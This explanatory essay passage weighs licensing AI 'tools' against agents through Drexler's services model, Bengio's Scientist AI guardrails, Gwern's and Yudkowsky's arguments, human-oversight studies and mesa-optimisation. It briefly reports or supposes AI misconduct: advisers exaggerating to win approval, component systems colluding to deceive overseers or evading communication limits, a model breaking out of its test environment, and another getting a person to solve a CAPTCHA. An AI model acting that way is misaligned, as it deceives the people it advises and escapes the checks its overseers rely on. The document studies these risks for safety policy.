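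Drexler's model still includes agents as products. A self-driving car plans and acts by itself, but it doesn't have to learn by itself. The manufacturer can collect the experience of the whole fleet, train an improved driver, test it and send it to every car. If the manufacturer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that a particular car in a fleet of N cars will encounter a given error is at most about 1/N.

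Drexler objects to agents that have open-ended goals in the world and modify themselves to pursue them. He thinks such agents would be harder to build than a collection of services, more dangerous, and no more useful.

### A drug designed by a chain of services

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), described a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Its instructions would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give such a broad task to one system. Biomedical research already consists of many separate jobs, supervised by people with different interests.

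Combining his scheme for engineering design with his list of the people who oversee medical research gives a chain like this for a new antibiotic:

| Stage | What the services do | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask researchers what they want and write a rough description | The disease, the budget and the side effects they would accept |
| Specification | Turn the description into measurable requirements | Whether the requirements match what they meant |
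| Design | Propose molecules, simulate and score them, then try again | Nothing until the search ends |
| Criticism | Look for faults and compare the best candidates | Which candidates to make |
| Testing | Run experiments and analyse the results | Whether to pay for trials, and whether to test on animals or people |
| Use | Track side effects and report failures | Whether to approve the drug, prescribe it and take it |

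The design stage might go through millions of molecules without anyone checking each one. People control it by setting the requirements beforehand and choosing among the results. Drexler doesn't regard their choices as an obstacle, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything, and the law already requires human oversight of medical trials. Services could also help, for instance by predicting which consequences of a plan people would object to.

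The committee that chooses the candidates depends on the services' advice, and the way developers score that advice can reward exaggeration. Suppose a good drug is worth 10 points, and the committee has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the recommendation. An adviser scored on actual results averages 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If it exaggerates the benefits and raises the chance of acceptance to 90 per cent, it averages 9 points for the same drug. An adviser scored on what would happen if the committee accepted gets 10 points whether or not it exaggerates.

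Drexler wants developers to score advice on the assumption that the client follows it. He warns that competition for customers could still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

### The risks he leaves in

A world of services would still be dangerous. Anyone with services that can build highly capable software could use them to build a dangerous agent. Drexler expects somebody to build a general-purpose agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see one. Criminals could also use the services directly, and companies could use them to make games more addictive. A set of services might even begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Looking back in 2023, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably.

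Drexler hopes that very capable services will arrive before strong rogue agents. People could then use the services to design defences and watch for such agents, and the defenders could have far greater resources. This offers little reassurance if the services and the agents arrive at the same time.

Drexler suggests interim guidelines for researchers rather than licensing. The guidelines would add very little to researchers' work because he considered the AI research of the time free of catastrophic risk. They would mostly record existing good practice, such as giving systems limited tasks, testing them before release and building them from separate modules. He also argues that if safety places little burden on developers, unsafe development is best seen as a problem of bad actors. Voluntary guidelines are a weak defence against bad actors, which is one reason a government might want a licence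 as well.

### What a licence for services would cover

A regulator who adopted the model would license each service for a stated task with stated resources. The licence for the antibiotic designer might allow it to receive a specification and return up to fifty molecules. The licence could also cap computing time, forbid memory between jobs and let the designer send its results only to the services that criticise them. Drexler points out that developers can set such limits from outside, even on a network whose workings nobody understands. An inspector could also check many of these limits from outside.

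Unlike a tools-only licence, such a licence could cover the self-driving car, which is an agent, because the car's task is limited. The regulator might refuse a licence for an adviser that had a permanent memory, unlimited computing time and all of a company's affairs as its subject, even if the adviser left every action to people.

The regulator would also have to examine how companies combine the services. Suppose the drug company gets tired of committee meetings and installs a program to choose the candidates. Every other service still performs exactly its licensed task, but the chain now runs from the specification to the laboratory without a person. (Services can also combine to do harm while people make every choice.)

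Nobody could check every combination of services in advance. A company with 100 licensed services has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. It would be more practical to license the program that coordinates the services, and to list in that licence the services that only a person may start.

A service that builds other services would be harder to license, because it could produce programs faster than any regulator could approve them. The regulator could instead approve the builder on condition that its products stay within fixed limits on tasks and resources. The applicant would then have to show that the builder cannot produce a service that exceeds those limits, which is much harder than showing that one scan reader works.

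### Whether one integrated agent would do better

The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo were among the critics who thought an integrated agent might outperform a collection of services. Services can lose information when one hands its work to another. For example, an agent that designed drugs and had also followed the clinical trials might use a pattern that nobody had thought to include in a specification.

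Drexler grants that training one system directly on a final result had worked impressively in games. But a general system must aim for many different results, and he asks which inputs and which score could teach it conversation, driving and AI research all at once. He also expects separately trained parts to handle unusual events better. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but the car could consult a broader model of human behaviour that also covers playgrounds, where this is common.

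Language models have weakened this answer, because one general-purpose model can translate, answer medical questions and write programs. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems. He thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting every ability into one system would be too complicated. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would now probably build them.

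Drexler still considered his account a good description of how people used AI, because developers adapted general-purpose models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He also knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised set of task-focused ones. This is a reasonable defence of his account, but it is less useful to a regulator, because if one model can perform a thousand services, the limits on each service have to come from the software and permissions around the model.

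The blogger Scott Alexander used an analogy to explain Drexler's original idea in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Alexander thought this made sense but had doubts. For example, someone planning a defence against a nuclear attack has few past cases to learn from and relies on common sense drawn from many fields. According to Alexander, Drexler thinks such reasoning may require new kinds of AI but would still be a service, and the AI need not be an agent.

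Alexander also worried that if developers trained a broad reasoner by letting it compete in simulated worlds, much as evolution shaped people, it might acquire drives before anyone noticed. Drexler argues that learning human skills does not bring human goals, though he concedes that this kind of training has its own risks. By 2023 he was less concerned, because language models had learned about the world mostly from text, with little need to act in it. Developers have since made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which makes his point less reassuring.

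People also choose what to look at, such as which books to read and whose advice to seek. Slate Star Codex raised the possibility that systems able to do this would eventually outperform those that can't. This doubt looks better founded now than it did in 2019. In the online shop, configuration C already chooses what to look at in a simple way, when it reads the result of one command before choosing the next.

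### Which decisions people would keep

In a Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander argued that if a collection of services is less effective than an agent, somebody will eventually want the agent. He added that Drexler disagreed, for reasons Alexander didn't understand. Many of the people who objected to the review cited an essay by the writer Gwern on why competition turns tools into agents. Drexler's report does contain an answer to Alexander's point, and it depends on the kind of decision involved.

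Drexler grants that machines will take over decisions where speed matters most, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares at high frequency, but strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a president or a company board loses little by choosing among them. A strategy that people approve slowly can still include fast responses. American nuclear strategy took decades of planning and revision, yet provides for a swift counterstrike. Drexler also expects people in senior positions to keep their authority.

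This argument is persuasive about presidents and boards, but most decisions are neither urgent nor strategic. The shop owner who approves two hundred commands would give up very little by letting the program run them without her approval, and she would save an evening. By Drexler's reasoning, she would choose the hosting company herself and leave the rest to the program. Her assistant would then be an agent with a limited task, which his model allows but a tools-only licence would forbid.

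### Whether the services add up to an agent

Critics have also objected that a collection of services may behave as one agent, whatever the individual services are like. One version of this objection uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some quantity. If capable services are consistent in this sense, it may seem that the whole collection must maximise something too.

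Drexler replies that consistency is a very weak condition. A program that does nothing or acts only once meets it. A group of consistent agents also need not be consistent as a whole, because there is no standard way to combine their aims. Agents that each choose rationally can even reach a result when all of them would prefer a different one. A client can also ask one service to criticise a competing service's proposal. Treating all the services as a single agent rules out that possibility by assumption.

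This shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but it doesn't rule out that some collections will be. Drexler accepts that this is a real concern, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects unwanted interactions between services to be routine, so researchers would gain experience with them before facing anything catastrophic.

He adds that the organisations using the services may themselves seek resources and power. A drug company can pursue profit for decades even though it is not a single mind, and it would choose services that helped it do so. Licensing each service by its task would not regulate the company's aims.

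In 2023, Drexler saw a risk in language models because they can play many characters, and one prompted to play a power-seeking machine could readily try to act like one. He expected careless, malicious or power-hungry people to remain the main threat.

### Agency architectures and composite systems

Drexler now works at RAND Europe, according to the *About the Author* page of his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His recent writing is more concerned with how to organise AI systems. The newsletter's archive lists a January 2025 post called "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", and in a June 2025 post he suggests that even the generalist has become a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, dates from around the start of 2026 and combines these ideas in what he calls agency architectures.

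Drexler models the use of AI on how people run large projects, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon. Several AI systems propose rival plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan with help from AI advisers. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the plan, each with a fixed budget and limited authority, while monitors report problems so that people can revise it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself. He argues that developers can choose not to build systems that work this way, however capable the component systems become.

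The arrangement could fail if the parts cooperated to deceive the people in charge. Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, different training and few ways to communicate, so that safety does not depend on trusting any one of them. Accountants and auditors work on a similar principle, which sometimes fails. Several critics reviewing a plan might miss the same fault if they were all copies of one model with different instructions. Limits on communication would also fail if the parts found a way around them. A regulator could plant faults in proposed plans and count how many the critics reported, but the result would apply only to the arrangement tested.

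*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also claims that AI development has gone in this direction, with systems made of several components becoming dominant and products sold as "agentic" mostly organising work on particular tasks. But having several components does not limit what a system does, as configuration D in the shop shows. Safety depends on whether each part has a limited task and whether people still make the choices between them.

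*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism, the habit of picturing AI as humanlike, as a cornerstone of Drexler's view. This rejection helps counter the assumption that intelligence always comes with a will to survive. It helps less with a language model that has learned from human writing and can imitate someone who wants to survive.

Aguirre also draws on the idea of services when he considers composite systems, in which people combine more limited AI systems and oversee the whole. His risk tiers would make the composite harder to license than its parts. A narrow, passive service that works at expert level is strong only in capability, so it belongs in RT-1. A large enough set of such services could be general as well as capable, which would move the composite to RT-2. If a customer could easily replace the people who make decisions between stages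 with another program, the composite would also count as autonomous and belong in RT-3. To keep it in RT-2, its developer would have to show that those people are hard to remove.

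## Scientist AI: a design meant to have no goals

Drexler's limits mostly depend on the software and permissions around a model, which a customer can change. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build a model that has no goals to restrain. In February 2025, he and twelve co-authors, including Michael Cohen, set out such a design, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

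Society would give up much less under a tools-only licence if developers could build a powerful system that qualified for it. Bengio thinks they can. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the idea that people must accept agents to get the benefits of AI.

### How it would answer a question

Scientist AI would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer.

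Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a new drug recovered more often than patients who didn't. One theory is that the drug works. The other is that doctors gave it mostly to healthier patients. The world model weights each theory by its prior multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the records if the theory were true. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior. If the theory about healthier patients is three bits longer, it starts with an eighth of the other theory's weight. If it also makes the records four times as likely, it ends up with half the other theory's weight, so its probability is 1/3 and the probability that the drug works is 2/3.

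A doctor then asks whether a randomised trial would find a benefit. Say the chance is 90 per cent if the drug works and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The inference machine averages over both theories:

(2/3 × 0.90) + (1/3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

An ordinary neural network could settle on the theory that the drug works and answer 90 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors want to avoid this overconfidence, which could be disastrous if the neglected theory predicted harm.

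Real questions involve too many theories to list. The inference machine would therefore be a neural network that learns to approximate the average, partly by practising on imaginary cases from the world model. Bengio and his co-authors compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, but the network can learn from games generated with those rules. More computation should bring the inference machine closer to the correct average, but even that average could be badly wrong if the data contained no sign of some danger.

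Most of the available data is text, and people lie and make mistakes. If a website claims that a pill cures colds, Scientist AI records only that the website made the claim. The website may have made it because the pill works or because it sells the pill, so the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A language model learns to predict what people would write, and it may pick up their drives, such as self-preservation, along with their style. Scientist AI is supposed to learn why people wrote something without learning to imitate them.

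### What the design leaves out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning, whereas a program that forecasts rain and is scored only on accuracy has no preferred outcome. The forecasting program would acquire a preference if its developer artificially gave rainy days twice the weight of dry ones.

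Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to output a probability. It would also have no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. Bengio and his co-authors think that removing any one element of agency would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They restrict two, goals and actions, in case one restriction fails.

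A hidden goal might still develop by accident. Bengio and his co-authors rely on the preference for short theories to make this less likely. A theory that contains a hidden agent takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits would cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for its predictions. This suggests that few of the theories would contain hidden agents, but the trained network only approximates the ideal weighting, and it might learn something that no theory describes. Bengio and his co-authors say that this threat needs more research.

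### Three uses

Scientists could use the system to choose experiments. In the drug example, collecting more records from the same hospital would do little to show which theory is right, because both predict similar records. A randomised trial would remove, on average, about 0.55 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about this. The system would suggest the trial, and people would decide whether to run it. A regulator could license this use under a tools-only rule.

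Bengio and his co-authors also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Finally, it could help researchers find out whether and how a safe superintelligent agent can be built. An untrustworthy agent might slip a back door into its successor's code, but they expect a system with no goals to answer honestly. They suggest that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one.

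### Blocking a dangerous action

The guardrail would work out the plausible readings of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the shop owner runs configuration D, the agent that works unsupervised for days, and gives the guardrail one rule: keep customers' records safe. The agent has copied the database and proposes to delete the original. The guardrail thinks it 95 per cent likely that the copy is complete and 5 per cent likely that some records are missing. (All these figures are invented.) Deletion would lead to harm with a probability of 0.1 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second:

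(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.046

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. If it used only the most likely theory, it would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and allow the deletion.

The agent then counts the records in both databases, and the numbers match. The probability of missing records falls to 0.2 per cent, which lowers the risk of harm to about 0.28 per cent, so the deletion can go ahead. But if "records" could plausibly include the server's logs, which the agent never copied, the guardrail should still block the deletion.

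The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the rule more exact. Its guardrail blocks an action if the log-odds of harm with the action exceed the log-odds without it by at least a threshold α. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance of getting into the old database if it stays online. Before the count, deletion raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.56, from −4.60 to −3.03. If α is 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks the deletion. After the count, deleting the database is safer than keeping it, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

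This version of the rule is lenient when the situation is already dangerous. With the same α, an action that raised the chance of harm from 40 to 55 per cent would pass. A regulator would probably want a cap on the total risk as well. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a system driving a car on a motorway. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a cautious default action to fall back on.

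Small risks also add up over many actions. If the agent took 200 actions, each with an independent 0.28 per cent risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 43 per cent (1 − 0.9972^200). The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, but leaves open how to divide it among individual actions.

The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, as Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Otherwise the agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail failed to recognise.

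All of this assumes that agents are legal. Under a strict tools-only rule, the shop's agent could not get a licence, so the guardrail would have nothing to check. Adding a guardrail would not make the agent a tool, because a program, not the owner, would be approving its actions. The guardrail would suit a different law, one that permitted agents if an independent predictor checked their actions. Bengio and his co-authors offer it as a precaution in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks. Their proposal makes it seem that society would give up less under a tools-only rule, but it doesn't by itself support such a rule.

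### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 5 per cent, savers stay calm and the chance is 5 per cent. If the forecast is 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so a system trained for accuracy could give either one, and its forecast would affect whether the bank fails.

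In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed asking about an imaginary world in which the answer is deleted before anyone reads it. The bank question then has a single correct answer, so the system has no choice to make. A second copy of the system would judge whether publishing that answer could do harm. But a saver wants to know what will happen in the real world, where other savers have read the forecast too.

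The 2026 paper deals with this by treating publication as an action whose effects the system can predict. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the scaffold chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. It could choose the 5 per cent forecast because it is safer. This is a better answer for the saver, but the scaffold now contains a preference about the outcome, although an inspector can read it.

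Training could also create a preference by accident. If a developer released several versions and kept the most accurate one, this selection would favour a version that made the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to train on a fixed set of data and forbid them from choosing between versions based on what happened after release. Developers can still add those events to the data for a later model. A company would find this rule hard to keep if it saw one version do badly with customers.

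The paper also defines mathematically what it means for a predictor to be indifferent to consequences. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely at the outset, swapping them should swap the predictor's answers and change nothing else. For example, a counter might move left or right along a number line, with the published forecast influencing its direction. Because left and right are mirror images, an indifferent predictor that pulled the counter towards 5 on one side would have to pull it equally towards −5 on the other, so it could not steer the counter to 5 from every position. The paper acknowledges that the predictor could still steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

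### Plans and loops

Another objection is that asking a predictor for the best plan turns it into a planner. A company could write 1,000 ten-year strategies, ask how likely each one is to double its profits, and rank them by the answers. Each answer might be an honest probability, but the whole procedure would work much like the strategy program that Cohen would ban if it were capable enough.

Ranking also favours mistakes, since the top strategy may be there because the system overestimated it or because it exploits a loophole that nobody thought to forbid. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that requests for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even without any reward in training. Averaging over many theories should produce fewer wild overestimates. Bengio and his co-authors would also have a guardrail examine the plans, and refuse questions with contradictory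 or nearly impossible premises, where the mathematics no longer determines a single answer. These measures might catch a dangerous plan, but the system would still be helping someone to plan.

Putting the predictor in a loop like the one in configuration C is an even easier way to turn it into an agent. The scaffold would repeatedly query the predictor for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and carry out each predicted action. This would work even though the predictor has no memory, because the scaffold stores a record of the earlier steps.

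Bengio and his co-authors describe this loop themselves and warn that a user could build one on purpose or by accident. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, along with security measures and legal restrictions on the system's use. They say technical measures alone won't be enough. Someone with their own copy of the system could leave out the guardrail. The 2026 paper's guarantees exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

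LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the design, expects its system to take actions such as searching and using tools. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code would handle these actions and that a guardrail would withhold risky answers. The predictor could qualify as a tool on its own, but the complete system might not if that code could choose a long series of actions without human involvement.

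### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. According to TRT World, he planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the most advanced systems. The short-term plan was to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model. This would be quicker, but the guardrail might keep human-like drives that the model learned by imitation, so the long-term plan is to train a system from scratch.

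By January 2026 Bengio was much more optimistic. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he was convinced people could build AI without hidden goals, though the leading laboratories were still pursuing agents. LawZero's main published result since then is the mathematical paper of July 2026.

Its central theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit even with its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply the share within a group, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R were one in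 a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that both numbers are small. The paper argues that serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that nothing in training rewards them. Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

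But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that consistently misclassified flattery as kindness could misjudge thousands of messages because of one fault, and the share of such guardrails could be far larger. The proof still holds, because the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny number is weak evidence about R. The paper admits that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. It suggests training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

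*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doesn't include a finished method for converting ordinary text into the records that training requires. It notes that other researchers had trained networks to generate theories of cause and effect from data, but only short theories in particular fields, and with networks much smaller than the leading models.

On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would need to train and test the core components at scale. Later that year, the CBS News article *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* still described LawZero as trying to develop trustworthy AI. By then, Bengio was calling on companies and governments to stop building ever more capable systems.

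As of late 2026, nobody appears to have built a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models. LawZero also does not appear to have published measurements of how accurately a complete Scientist AI answers questions, or how often its guardrail stops a harmful action. A developer applying for a tools-only licence today would have to submit a language model trained by imitation and reward, the methods that Bengio wants to replace.

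## The argument that tools turn into agents

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a very capable tool would need most of the same safety work as an agent, because it is very hard to turn "just make suggestions" into a program. He didn't claim that agents were safer than tools.

Karnofsky's tool was supposed to score the possible actions and report the best one. Yudkowsky replied that no program can check every possible action, even in some puzzles. After mathematicians proved that at least one position of a Rubik's Cube takes 20 moves to solve, researchers needed another 15 years to find a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. A machine that planned better than people in many fields would have to do original research and write its own programs, so its calculations would be much more open-ended than a route planner's.

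Reporting the best action is difficult too. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, doctors can't confirm this by reading the sequence. A developer might therefore reward explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which this fails. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. The machine has met the patient's request and the developer's criterion, because the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast was accurate.

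Karnofsky answered that developers often make programs understandable even when they work nothing like human thought, as with Google Maps. Part of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns a scoring step that language models mostly lack, but his point about checking still applies whenever the shop owner approves a command she doesn't understand.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that most software is naturally a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mix and computers move data around in memory without human approval. People mostly notice the programs that prompt them for decisions, so they overestimate how common such programs are. Developers leave people out when asking them isn't worthwhile. But he admitted that he couldn't yet say precisely what a person adds by approving a machine's suggestion.

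### The price of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern generalizes the point about cost. He argues that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that systems that choose their own data, computations and experiments learn better. If both claims are true, a company that uses only tools will be slower than its rivals and get worse answers.

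Moving the online shop's database might take 200 commands. If the owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, that takes 100 minutes. A program that needs three seconds per command could finish alone in 10 minutes, so her review makes the job 11 times as long. Making the program ten times faster would only reduce the total from 110 minutes to 101.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Gwern applies it to share trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement in the software can make the firm's decisions more than twice as fast.

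He also describes chess tournaments in which people played with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. The shop owner may change her mind about what she wants halfway through the job, so she has something to contribute for longer than the grandmasters did.

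### What the reviewer catches

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask people by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters swapped the command in one approval request for a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic command checker blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands.

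If one of the shop's 200 commands were dangerous, and the owner did as well as the average tester, she would catch it in about one of every seven moves. She would spend roughly 12 hours on review for each dangerous command she stopped.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make automatic checking the default. The testers weren't risking their own code, and someone who spent 30 seconds on each command would probably catch more problems. Real users approve 97 per cent of requests, but most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they have more to say about a few large choices than about hundreds of small ones.

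Smaller studies by outside researchers also found that people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the others and remained confident.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which employees of a large technology company used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In a later study with twelve participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

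*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that developers should design agents to support the people overseeing them, with deliberate pauses and staff rotation. Human review can still improve results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems with almost equal accuracy, in which people had to review about 30 per cent of one system's work and 39 per cent of the other's to reach 76 per cent reliability.

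Many users already skip some approvals rather than wait for better designs. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests. In August, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In terms of the shop example, the default in the same product moved from configuration B to something close to C. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a response to a US government consultation in which Microsoft also argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

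This is the best evidence for the economic half of Gwern's argument. It also weakens the case for a licence that relies on approval of every step, because the owner bears the full delay and gets little protection. The protection from a licence that withheld the passwords wouldn't depend on her attention.

### Systems that choose what to learn from

Gwern argues that a program learns more efficiently when it chooses its own data. For example, an engineer might want to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, at which a glue fails. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand of them to find the answer to within a degree or so. If the program can choose the temperatures, it can start at 512 degrees, see whether the glue holds and discard half the range. By repeating this, it can narrow the range to one degree in ten tests.

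In simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε with random data and as log(1/ε) with chosen data. The gain from choosing data can be much smaller in harder problems.

Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions no person had reached.

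He adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, and then it is a tool. The proof covers only performance, not safety, and it assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside a computer, such as a network giving some words in a sentence more attention than others, or a training program selecting the most useful examples. A licensing rule based on who makes the decisions in the outside world would allow these. Language models are also evidence against the strongest version of his claim, because they learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text. A developer could use agent-like methods in the laboratory and still sell the finished model as a tool.

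A tool-only licensing rule would make answers worse when a system has to gather information after the customer asks a question. Under a strict rule, a research assistant that reads one search result before choosing the next search might not get a licence, even if it only ever produced written reports. The regulator could allow harmless searches, but would then have to decide how many actions a tool may take.

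### Goals that arise in training

A system might also pursue goals even though its permissions make it look like a tool. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how training could produce such a system by accident. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because the search for a design that keeps water in was done by a person and not by the cap.

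Training is a search through possible networks. It may find a network that also searches, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Their simple model of when this would happen compares two ways of using a fixed amount of training effort, P. Training can fit the network directly to each of N different situations, or it can spend f(x) of the effort on giving the network the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself. The total effort applied to each situation is then:

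(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With 5 situations, a network that does no searching gets 200 units of effort in each, while one with x = 50 gets 150. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 55. Searching helps when situations vary a lot, because the network can work out an answer for each one as it arrives. A general-purpose model has to deal with far more variety than a program that reads medical scans, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that using a collection of narrow services, as Drexler proposed, might reduce the problem.

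The network's objective may also differ from the one its developers had in mind. For example, a program trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and a red chair, it might go to the chair.

An AI adviser with the wrong objective could choose its advice for its effect on the person reading it. A tool licence based on who carries out the actions would not detect this, and that person's judgement would be the only protection.

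Developers can also deliberately train an adviser to influence people. Gwern describes how YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch to one that used reinforcement learning. The new system's lead author called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and attributed the gain to accounting for the later effects of recommendations. Viewers still choose every video, so the recommender would probably qualify as a tool, but its developers trained it to change what viewers do next.

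Hubinger and colleagues offered theory rather than experiments, and said the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Both models were pursuing goals that people had set, but they took steps that nobody had planned. This gives some support to the claim that AIs become more driven, but it isn't evidence that training had given either model a different goal of its own.

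A tool can recommend an agent without having a hidden goal. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a person who asks for the best plan usually has one especially useful resource, the AI itself. If the shop owner asked for the cheapest way to move her database, an honest answer might be that she should give the program her passwords.

### What agents have been worth so far

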